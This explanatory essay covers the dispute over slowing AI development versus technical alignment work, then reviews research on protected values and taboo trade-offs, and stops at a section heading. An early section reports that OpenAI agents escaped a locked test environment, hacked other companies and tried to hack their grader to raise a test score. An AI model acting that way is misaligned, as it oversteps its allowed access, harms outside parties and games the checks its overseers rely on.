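# Sacred values, group identity and how AI safety communities judge competing alignment approaches

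## The dispute over slowing AI development and making it safe

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing grave harm, including human extinction. People who share that aim disagree about how to pursue it. Some favour the slowdown approach, in which companies and governments would pause, slow or stop the development of the most capable systems. Others take the technical approach and research ways to make such systems safe, usually while development continues. Many people favour both, but the argument has become heated, and some on each side suspect that the other side's beliefs come more from fervour or self-interest than from evidence.

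Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, describes as making models' actions match human values and intentions. This is difficult because engineers adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well, rather than writing rules for its behaviour, and a model that scores well may have learned something other than what they wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that some of its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies. They did this to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

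The larger fear is of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform all of humanity at most cognitive tasks. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, a rival company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He also says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

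### What each approach proposes

The most ambitious slowdown proposals rely on governments. A global treaty could ban or delay the building of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay it until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). The usual objection is that rivals would not comply. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause".

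In a coordinated pause, the leading companies agree to stop training stronger models for a fixed time or until they meet some condition. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that when a test finds dangerous capabilities in one company's model, that company and its competitors all stop. Competition law is an obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

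A company can also stop alone, without anyone else's agreement. Axios likens this position to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks losing to the rest. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models, though both were reportedly still working on more powerful ones. Some people go further and hold that safety-minded companies and staff must stop at once, a view the blogger Scott Alexander called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness".

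On the technical side, interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns of activity inside a model correspond to which concepts or steps of reasoning. They test a guess by altering the pattern and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. If the method worked well enough, researchers could use it to detect a model that was planning to deceive its operators.

Evaluations examine a model from the outside, by setting it tasks to learn what it can do, such as breaking into a network, and what it tends to do when it has the chance to cheat. A Google DeepMind researcher, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "we cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

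Other researchers change how the model learns. In one common method, people or other models rate its answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The method's weakness is that it rewards whatever pleases the rater. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI's runaway agents even tried to hack into the "grader" that scored them.

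Theorists work further from present systems. They try to state mathematically what it would mean for a machine to have a goal, or to accept correction from its operators, before anyone builds one strong enough to resist. A newer plan is to use AI to do alignment research, in the hope that if models speed up all research, they will speed up safety research too. The worry is that researchers would then have to trust the work of these systems before knowing whether the systems are trustworthy.

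The two approaches are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because a slowdown gives researchers more time for technical work. Amodei argues that an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Mowshowitz also quotes a commentator who used to think delay was pointless but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers. The commentator now thinks six more months might decide the outcome. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides.

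The remaining dispute is mostly about hard factual questions: how difficult alignment is, whether rivals would keep an agreement, and whether a safety-minded company leading the race makes it safer or only faster. On the last question, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

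### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

For a long time, even people who feared that AI could cause human extinction rarely treated slowing it down as a strategy. The late-2022 AI Impacts essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* criticizes them for dismissing the idea, since not building a machine that could kill everyone seems an obvious option to consider.

The public campaign began in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its signers, 31,810 by the institute's count, asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. The pause would cover only this training, not AI development in general,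 and companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signers also asked for public funding of technical safety research. The best-known demand for a pause thus already included a good part of the technical safety programme.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He asks what anyone would have done with the time, since models were then too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world. In his view, studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a serious objection to the half of the letter about research. It applies less to the half about regulation and auditing, which can start before there is a dangerous model to inspect.

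Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, signed it after having signed the pause letter, as Mila announced in 2023. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed the statement. It named a danger but no remedy, which is presumably why the heads of the companies and some of their critics could all sign it.

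That agreement did not extend to a remedy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. The signers include Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs*. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. A forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, urged them to do so, arguing that their casual public remarks already came close to the text.

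During 2026, AI companies became more open to slowing development. In January, Amodei (2026) called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. By June, his company, Anthropic, was asking for a shared mechanism that would let AI developers and governments slow or temporarily pause together, Quartz (2026) reported. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

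Mowshowitz, who prints the full text, reports that the first day's signatures included 546 from Anthropic (roughly 10% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (roughly 3%) and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind (roughly 2%). The percentages are based on LinkedIn headcounts. Many signers work on technical safety, including Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

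Some long-standing advocates of a slowdown found the statement weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, called it "softpedaling". He objected that its references to "security measures" and "oversight" made the problem look solvable by normal techniques, when neither would contain a machine that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz disagrees with Soares here, though much more about tactics than about the risk. He agrees that the wording is vague but thinks the vagueness was right, because it let people with very different views of the danger sign.

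In early September, the New York State Assembly (2026) released a statement in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that week, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

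Amodei published his own call on 12 September, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what the others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones, with attention to how it could be verified. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) explains that the second step might need waivers from American antitrust law.

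Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk responded with support. Huamani reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rejected a coordinated slowdown and said that each company could pace itself. Pacing in Amodei's sense is a mild form of the slowdown approach. In a November essay, he proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, but repeated that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

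### The communities involved

Two overlapping networks, the rationalists and the effective altruists, took up AI safety well before most companies did. Rationalists gather around the website LessWrong and share an interest in reasoning well under uncertainty. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many people on the safety teams of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came from these networks, as did many of those teams' fiercest critics. Protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI campaign in the street for a halt to AI development. Academic researchers form another group, whose best-known members are Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

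People move between these groups, sometimes painfully. Joe Benton left a safety team at Anthropic in 2026. In a post that ABC News quotes, he described the choice his former colleagues see: "either they stop and other, less conscientious people take their place", or they carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm themselves.

That choice reflects an old division in ethics. Consequentialists hold that we should judge acts or rules by their outcomes, so a consequentialist on a safety team asks whether the world is safer with her inside the company or outside it. A deontological rule forbids or requires a kind of act regardless of the outcome in the particular case. Someone who follows the rule "never help to build a thing that may kill everyone" resigns without comparing the outcomes of staying and leaving.

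People can support either approach because of its expected outcomes or as a rule. A consequentialist may back a treaty because she expects it to save the most lives. Amodei is making a point about outcomes when he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but another person could hold the same view as a rule.

### What distortion means

A distortion here means a judgement of an approach that departs from what the judge's own goals, prior beliefs and evidence support. Suppose a man wants to reach the airport as fast as he can and trusts his traffic app, which shows that the motorway is clear. He has told his friends for years that only fools take the motorway, so he decides that the app must be wrong today and takes the back roads. His judgement is distorted, even if an accident then blocks the motorway and the back roads turn out to be faster. A neighbour who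 takes the back roads for the view doesn't make this mistake, and neither does a driver with good reason to distrust the app.

Disagreement about a slowdown is therefore not evidence of distortion. Two careful people can disagree because one thinks China would keep a treaty and the other doubts it, or because one gives more weight to the patients a delayed medicine would have saved.

Strong moral belief biases people only when it changes their answer to a question it has no bearing on, such as whether inspectors could detect a secret training run. Someone who puts the chance of everyone dying at 10% has good reason to be appalled, and Coxon's phrase about gambling with lives, though heated, may be a fair description of odds like Hubinger's.

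Both sides already make accusations of this kind. Amodei warned in January 2026 against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way", and wrote that some of the least sensible voices had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. The forum post about the *Superintelligence Statement* calls it "awfully convenient" that company heads believe coordination is impossible, since their money and status depend on that belief. Neither accusation shows that the other side is wrong, because a belief that is convenient or fervently held can still be true and well supported. But either accusation could be right about particular people. For example, an advocate of a slowdown might dismiss a sound interpretability result because accepting it would seem to excuse the companies, and a safety researcher at one of those companies might dismiss a workable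 plan for verifying a treaty because accepting it would make her job harder to defend.

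## Protected values: why some trade-offs are refused

Moral commitment could distort a judgement about AI by removing one consideration from the comparison. Psychologists call a value protected when a person refuses to trade it against other values, whatever the amounts. When asked how many animal species we should let die out each year, someone with a protected value about species would answer none, under any circumstances. People hold protected values about forests, human life and the sale of organs, and someone could hold one about helping to build dangerous AI.

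In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that people refuse these trade-offs because they hold deontological rules about acts. On their account, a woman who won't cut down an old forest for any sum is following a rule against cutting it down, rather than putting an enormous price on the forest. People with such rules care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results.

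Several predictions follow. If the wrong lies in the act, felling a large forest breaks the rule no more than felling a small one. People should therefore show quantity insensitivity, judging a violation the same whatever the size of its effects. They should object to their own participation even when it changes nothing. They should also see the rule as binding on everyone, including people who reject it, and get angry when someone breaks it. And because life forces hard choices, they should be tempted to deny that any trade-off exists.

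### Weights and absolute rules

Standard theories of choice assume that people weigh one good against another. Suppose an option *a* brings amounts q₁(a), q₂(a) and so on of the things a person values, and she gives each a weight. The value of the option is then

V(a) = w₁q₁(a) + w₂q₂(a) + …

and she picks the option with the highest total. The weights set an exchange rate, since w₁/w₂ units of the second good make up for the loss of one unit of the first. The rate may be a million to one, but as long as it is finite, a large enough offer will win her over (if such an offer is possible).

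In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) describe the trade-off rate for someone with a protected value as infinite. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. Taken literally, it would make any chance of losing something infinitely valuable infinitely bad, so a one-in-a-million risk to a forest would count for as much as its certain destruction. If a forest and a human life both have infinite value, the formula can't rank them.

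A person following a rule first strikes out every option it forbids and then weighs whatever is left. Amounts matter only at the second stage, so the size of a violation shouldn't affect the refusal. A thesis, *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, describes people with protected values as unwilling rather than unable to make trade-offs, because moral prohibitions so often take the form "thou shalt not kill". However, rules give no guidance when every option breaks one.

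### What people say about their protected values

Baron and Spranca measured concern with one's own participation by asking people to imagine being offered stock in a company that does something they object to, such as destroying forests. If they decline, another buyer will take the stock, and their decision won't affect its price. Buying it therefore makes no difference to the forest, but people with protected values for forests still tend to say it is wrong. Another item asked whether people had more of a duty to stop their own government than a foreign one, given equal influence over both. Across the five studies in *Protected Values*, each of the predicted properties was associated with resistance to trade-offs.

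The question about stock resembles the choice that Joe Benton described, since anyone who resigns may make room for someone less conscientious. It doesn't matter who owns the shares, but a careless replacement on a safety team could do real damage, so staying and leaving may lead to different outcomes.

In 1996, Lim and Baron tested the whole set of predictions on 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. The students judged 20 actions, such as logging untouched forest, exporting toxic waste to poorer countries and letting people sell their organs. For each action, they could say that they did not oppose it, would allow it only if the benefits were great enough, or would not allow it under any circumstances. Lim and Baron counted the last answer as a protected value. Students gave that answer in 54.5% of cases, and the figure was high partly because the researchers had picked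 actions likely to provoke it.

The table compares students with a protected value to students who opposed an action but would have accepted it for a large enough benefit. Each percentage is the share who agreed, averaged over the 20 actions.

| Statement about the action | Opposed, not absolutely | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| It is worse if twice as many people do it | 50% | 36% |
| Any investment in those who do it is wrong | 51% | 84% |
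| Everyone has a duty to try to stop it, whether they think so or not | 58% | 83% |
| It would be wrong even where everybody approved | 62% | 87% |
| Those who call it necessary are only serving themselves | 60% | 85% |
| Anger at the thought of it (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.25 | 4.29 |

The students with protected values felt more strongly about the actions, yet fewer of them thought that more of the same was worse, so strength of feeling can't explain the result in the first row. But the gap is only 14 points, and half of the ordinary opponents didn't agree with the statement either, so you couldn't identify the people with protected values from this answer alone.

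Posturing doesn't explain much. Students with protected values were slightly more likely to say that people may exaggerate their opposition in public (50% versus 43%), but the difference was reversed for nearly half of the actions.

The row about self-interest matters most for a dispute between two camps. Students who mildly opposed an action were no more suspicious of its defenders than students who didn't oppose it at all (60% in both groups). Only students who refused the action absolutely were more suspicious. Lim and Baron interpret this as a form of denial, because if your opponents are merely selfish, you don't have to consider whether they have a point. The charge that AI company heads find it "awfully convenient" to think coordination impossible is the same kind of accusation, though it may also be true.

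Baron looked for denial more directly in an experiment he describes in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* (2003). He told people about acts that would benefit the person who did them, such as a man having himself cloned for cells that would protect him from Alzheimer's disease. He then asked how stopping the act would affect that person. In the four cases for which he gives figures, between 42% and 61% of all answers conceded that stopping the act would be bad for the person. Among people who would forbid the act absolutely, only 10% to 20% conceded this.

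This is close to what a distortion would look like, because whether a man is better off without Alzheimer's is not a moral question. But the experiment can't show whether people opposed cloning before they believed it makes people miserable. Someone who already believed that would have an ordinary reason to oppose cloning.

### Harm done and harm allowed

If protected values are rules about acts, they should restrain what people do more than what they let happen. Many people already show omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an act as worse than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. In a 1990 study that Baron recounts, people imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would remove that danger but could itself kill. For most people, the highest acceptable vaccine risk was well below 9 in 10,000, and for the reluctant ones it averaged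 about 5 in 10,000.

Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, tested whether protected values make omission bias larger. In one of their problems, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them, but the changing water level would wipe out 2 species downstream. Participants were asked whether they would open the dam, and the largest number of lost species at which they still would. Someone who only counts species should answer 19. The lower the answer, the greater the omission bias, and some people would not open the dam if even one species would be lost.

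In three experiments, people with a protected value for the thing at stake showed more of this bias than others. That fits the theory well, but people without protected values had the bias too. When Baron and Leshner repeated the test with eight such problems, the correlation between people's share of protected values and the average harm they would accept was −0.35, a modest link that leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

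Ritov and Baron also found, in one experiment, that some people would sacrifice a value to prevent a loss but not to achieve a gain. Supporters of continued AI development argue both that it will cure diseases, which is a gain, and that stopping would let China win, which is a loss. If the pattern carries over, the argument about China should persuade some people who aren't persuaded by the one about diseases, even if the stakes are equal.

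Carmen Tanner and Douglas Medin, psychologists at Northwestern University, thought the dam question was lopsided because it gave people ample room to show reluctance to act but almost none to show eagerness. For *Protected Values* (2004), they therefore gave 78 students four environmental problems in which acting and not acting had the same expected result. In one, contaminated water threatens the health of 720 children. A vaccination programme is certain to protect 240 of them, while doing nothing gives a one-third chance that all 720 stay healthy and a two-thirds chance that none do. Other students saw versions in which acting was the gamble, or in which the outcomes were described as the number of children harmed instead of the number saved.

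Students with protected values in three or four of the problems chose to act 66% of the time, against 45% for students with none or one. Having more protected values therefore went with choosing to act more often, the opposite of omission bias. The wording of the problems mainly affected students with few protected values. When a problem described lives or species saved, these students chose to act 69% of the time if acting was the safe option and 13% if it was the gamble. When it described losses, the figures were 31% and 69%. Students with many protected values mostly preferred to act under either wording.

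The result contradicts Ritov and Baron less than it seems to, because Tanner and Medin defined protected values differently. Baron asks whether an act is unacceptable however great the benefits, which identifies people with a prohibition. Tanner and Medin asked whether people should do something "no matter how small the benefits", which identifies people with a duty. People who think everyone must vaccinate can be expected to choose to vaccinate. The students' explanations support this reading, since they mentioned an obligation to help for more than a third of the choices to act, but a prohibition for only 13% of the choices not to act.

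The study does show that a protected value can lead a person to act as well as hold her back. *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, a later review, argues that absolute duties to act are relatively rare because they could create infinite obligations. A person can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing, but a duty to save every species would take up her whole life and still be unfulfilled.

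Both kinds could appear in the AI dispute. "Never help to build it" is a prohibition, which a person can satisfy by resigning. SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") adds a duty to raise awareness. A person who holds as a rule that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first also has a duty. That duty is very demanding because fulfilling it depends on what other countries do.

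### How firm the refusals are

People who say they would never accept a trade-off may not have thought of the exceptions. Baron and Leshner tested this in seven experiments. In the first, 50 students judged 13 situations, such as buying clothes made with child labour, and called 57% of them unacceptable however great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would change their minds. They thought of some for about half of these refusals, but withdrew only about one refusal in ten.

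A later experiment with a comparison group gave a clearer result. When people had to search for a counterexample, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34%. On issues where the same people didn't have to search, it barely changed (46% before and 47% after). Thinking of an exception on one issue, such as forests, doesn't seem to make people question their views on another, such as fish.

Refusals also weakened when the chance of harm was small. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to play a government official deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. The wheat might bring a benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and might do harm, such as driving a wild plant to extinction. Some people said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, or would not accept it even then. They nonetheless approved it in 43% of these cases when the benefit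 was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million.

An absolute rule against risking the plant would forbid even a very small chance of harm. People may treat so small a chance as zero, which would make their choices consistent with the rule, but that doesn't explain the results of the last experiment, in which the amount of harm varied from 1 violation to 125. People with protected values responded to the amount about as much as everyone else did, even though they say that quantity doesn't matter. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held".

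The strength of these refusals depends on the stakes. When the chance of harm from the wheat rose to 1 in 10, people with protected values approved it in under 8% of cases, compared with 34% for people without them. Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is above 1 in 10, and the harm is far worse than losing a plant, so we shouldn't expect refusals about AI to disappear just because they do when the chance of harm is 1 in 10 million.

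Responsibility seems to matter too. Baron reports that protected values affected people's decisions less when they imagined being the official solely responsible for the decision than when they imagined answering an opinion poll. People inside AI companies and people commenting from outside may therefore differ in how absolute they sound, even if they started with the same values.

How a researcher asks the question can even reverse the result. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* (2007), Bartels and Medin gave 74 students the dam problem and two others, about food for refugees and the logging of forests. Half of the students answered Ritov and Baron's version, in which they stated the largest loss they would accept. The other half answered a series of yes-or-no questions about whether they would open the dam if doing so killed 2, 6,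 10, 14 or 18 species downstream.

Students who held more protected values about the things at stake accepted less harm to prevent a greater one under the first method (a correlation of −0.57), but more under the second (+0.38). Protected values on unrelated subjects, such as jailing people for their political views, did not correlate significantly with the answers under either method, so a general preference for rules probably doesn't explain the results.

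Bartels and Medin think that asking people for a limit makes them consider whether to cause any harm at all, whereas giving them a list of amounts leads them to assume they will make some trade and to look for the best one. They compare this to owning a family heirloom. You may refuse to sell it at any price, but if you do decide to sell, the same attachment makes you hold out for the best price. Similarly, the person who cares most about fish may be the one who most wants to save 20 species even if 18 others are lost.

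Bartels and Medin acknowledge a problem with the scoring in a note that credits Baron. A student who said yes to every question got the top score for sensitivity to quantity, although she might have opened the dam whatever the numbers were. So the second method may partly have measured a firm duty to act, as Tanner and Medin's did. Bartels (2008) got a related result in a different way. People's moral rules affected whether they approved of a harmful decision when they judged it on its own, but when they judged two decisions side by side, the total harm mattered and the difference between doing harm and allowing it did not.

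This makes it risky to classify anyone in the AI dispute from a single statement. The question "Would you ever work for a company that is racing to build superintelligence?" resembles the first method and will tend to draw an absolute answer. If shown several jobs that do different amounts of good and harm, the same person might compare them carefully.

### An invented case: staying or leaving

Suppose a safety researcher is deciding whether to leave an AI company. If she leaves, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If she stays, it is 20 − x + y per cent, where x is the number of percentage points her safety work removes and y is the number she adds by helping the company speed up AI. The numbers are invented and far too large for one employee, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

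If y is 2, a researcher who weighs outcomes stays once x exceeds 2. When x is 5, for example, staying lowers the risk to 17%. A researcher who follows the rule "never help to build a thing that may kill everyone" leaves whether x is 5 or 15. An observer who knew the numbers could therefore tell the two researchers apart.

Suppose now that y is 12 and that safety work can lower the risk by at most 10 points. Staying then means a risk of at least 22%, so the weighing researcher never stays either. No realistic promise about the value of her safety work will change her mind, and to a colleague she may sound just as absolute as the rule-follower. Refusal alone therefore doesn't show that someone holds a protected value. The colleague would also need to know what she would do if x could rise above 12. Experiments that vary the stakes for safety researchers could test this.

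Staying is no better evidence of how a researcher reasons than leaving is. One researcher may believe she has an absolute duty never to abandon safety work. She stays even when x is 3 and y is 12, although staying raises the risk to 29%. When y is 2, she makes the same choice as a researcher who weighs the trade-off, so observers can't tell the two apart by that choice.

Both researchers could follow their rules and still estimate x and y accurately, and Baron accepts that a simple rule sometimes leads to better results than judging each case. A rule becomes a problem if it affects the estimates. The researcher who leaves may decide that x must be zero, because otherwise leaving would have a downside. The one who stays may decide that y must be zero, because otherwise her safety work would do some of the harm she joined the company to prevent.

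## Taboo trade-offs: how people react when one is proposed

A community holds a value sacred when it treats the value as beyond comparison or exchange with ordinary goods. Offering to exchange a sacred value for an ordinary good, such as money, is a taboo trade-off. Trade-offs usually come up because somebody proposes one, and people who hear the proposal also form a view of the proposer. If a community holds human survival sacred, a member who asks how much risk to it would be acceptable may lose standing whatever the answer is, and other members may learn not to ask.

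### Why some exchanges offend

Some comparisons are hard because people have no practice at making them, but Fiske and Tetlock (1997) argue in *Taboo Trade-offs* that lack of practice can't explain why other comparisons cause offence. If a stranger asked how much money you would take for your daughter, you would feel insulted rather than puzzled.

Their explanation starts from four models that people use to organise their dealings with each other. Under communal sharing, members of a group use something in common without keeping count, as citizens do with clean air. Authority ranking ranks people, so that some defer to others. Equality matching keeps things even, as when each voter gets one vote. Market pricing compares unlike things by ratio, usually a price. Trades within one model are rarely controversial. People take offence when someone uses one model to value a thing that belongs to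 another, for example by offering to buy votes. They are most offended when someone puts a price on a communal relationship, but a move in the other direction, such as treating a customer like family, may even seem nice.

Cultures differ over which model applies to what, so an ordinary exchange in one place can be taboo in another. Two people at the same AI conference might differ in the same way when asked how much a lead over a rival is worth. Someone who thinks of advanced AI systems as products will hear a normal business question, while someone who thinks first of everyone's survival may hear an attempt to put a price on that survival.

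Fiske and Tetlock sum up the problem with taboo trade-offs as "to compare is to destroy". A father who names a price for his child has already failed as a father, however high the price. But officials have to make some of these trade-offs, because money and organs are scarce. Fiske and Tetlock expect them to avoid blame by speaking vaguely, passing the decision to someone else or delaying it, and think candid reasoning would protect them least. If so, the public statements of AI companies and campaign groups are a poor guide to the trade-offs their leaders have considered.

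### Outrage and cleansing

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) proposed a model of how people react to a taboo trade-off, such as a politician's proposal to let would-be parents bid for orphans. According to the model, people who hear the proposal see a threat to a value their community holds sacred. They also feel contaminated by having considered the idea, even if they rejected it within seconds.

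They then respond with moral outrage and moral cleansing. Moral outrage combines harsh judgements of the politician's character, anger or contempt, and a wish to punish both him and anyone who lets him off. Moral cleansing means reaffirming one's own commitment to the value, perhaps by volunteering for a children's charity. The model predicts that both reactions grow stronger the longer someone considers the forbidden exchange.

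In the first of five experiments, Tetlock and colleagues surveyed 127 students from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. The students rated five routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine that the researchers expected to be taboo, such as votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones.

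There were only 12 libertarians, and they hardly minded either kind. They saved their anger for "moral busy bodies" who want to regulate other people's bargains. *The boundaries of the thinkable* (Tetlock and Oppenheimer, 2008) later described how each community of believers protects different values, such as property rights among libertarians and the unborn among opponents of abortion. A member who asks what is so special about the group's value comes across as stupid or ill-intentioned.

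The students also said how willing they were to join a campaign against the sale of adoption rights. Liberals who answered after rating the purchases averaged 5.68 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for those who answered beforehand, and conservatives showed a similar rise. The order made no difference to libertarians or Marxists. Contamination could explain the rise, but Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that reading the list may also have persuaded students that the people who wanted to sell such things were a real political force.

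### When thinking counts against you

In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or use the money for other needs such as better equipment and higher salaries. In another, he had to choose which of two equally sick boys would get the only available liver, a tragic trade-off because it forces a choice between two sacred values. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly and easily, and others that he found the decision very difficult and took a long time.

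Outrage reached 5.71 on the seven-point scale when Robert thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital. It was 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once and 3.43 when he saved him after long thought, although Johnny got the liver either way. In the choice between the two boys, by contrast, a quick decision caused more outrage (4.37) than a slow one (3.18).

Participants were also more willing to help a campaign for organ donation when Robert had struggled for a long time over the money, whichever option he chose. Their willingness averaged 5.33, compared with 4.46 when he had not struggled.

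If AI safety communities react the same way, a researcher who says "I spent a month asking whether a lead would be worth the added risk, and decided it wouldn't" will get less credit than one who says the idea never crossed her mind. That would be perverse, because the first researcher has done some of the work the decision requires.

Observers may also mark Robert down without feeling contaminated, because a man who needs a long time to choose a child over salaries may choose salaries next time. *Moral character evaluation* (Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum, 2020) found that people judge others partly by what they infer those others were thinking, and that they do so without prompting. On this account, the time Robert took is evidence about his character, though it is good evidence only if he was tempted by the money rather than checking whether the operation would work.

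### Forbidden statistics and heretical questions

The other three experiments dealt with facts and reasoning, where a distortion would do more harm. Two of them used what Tetlock and colleagues call forbidden base rates, statistics that are relevant to a judgement but that a community finds offensive to use.

In the third experiment, 199 students read about an insurance executive. In three towns, fire or burglary damaged 10% of homes each year, and in three others under 1%. Some students were told that the risky towns were 85% Black, some that they were 85% white, and others nothing about race. An earlier questionnaire had sorted the students by their views on race. When the risky towns were mostly Black, racial liberals rated charging every town the same price 6.60 out of 9, compared with 4.94 for moderates. The liberals supported it less when the risky towns were mostly white, though the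 risk of damage was the same.

Yet the liberals were no more likely than anyone else to call the statistics inaccurate, or to argue that equal prices would be more profitable in the long run. They said that using the statistics would be wrong even if they were true. Their moral objection didn't change their factual beliefs, whereas in Baron's cloning experiment, people who would ban an act also tended to deny that it benefited anyone. But the analysis seems to rest on only about 40 students, so it could have missed a modest effect.

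In the fourth experiment, 330 people set the price of fire insurance for a homeowner in a high-risk part of Columbus, Ohio. Some then learned that 70% of the area's residents were Black, and could change their price. In this group, 27 of 52 liberals lowered it, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals who had learned about the racial mix also expressed more interest in a rally for racial equality and in African American cultural events. They were somewhat more willing to help search for a missing student, too, which has nothing to do with race. This last result counts slightly against the model, which had predicted that people would repair the particular value under threat.

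The fifth experiment tested heretical counterfactuals, what-if claims that treat a sacred story like any other. One claim was that if Joseph had left Mary, Jesus would have grown up without a father and had a different personality. Among 225 students, Christian fundamentalists resisted such claims most (7.4 out of 9, against 5.4 for moderate believers). Their outrage averaged 5.40, compared with 3.31 among fundamentalists who judged similar claims about ordinary people.

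Not all of that resistance is bias. If a fundamentalist believes that God planned the life of Jesus, it follows that Joseph could not have derailed the plan by leaving. One participant wrote that God "foresaw and foreclosed these possibilities". Similarly, someone with good reason to think that alignment will take 50 years isn't biased when she dismisses the question of what happens if it takes two. Someone who has studied the Chinese government closely isn't biased either when he dismisses the question of what happens if it keeps a treaty. But these reasons don't justify the anger, because raising an unlikely premise doesn't make someone wicked.

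Tetlock and colleagues measured what people said they would do, but didn't check whether they did it, for example by attending a rally. Unfortunately, direct replications of the five experiments seem to be scarce, even though much of the theory depends on the finding about Robert's slow decision.

### Changing the description

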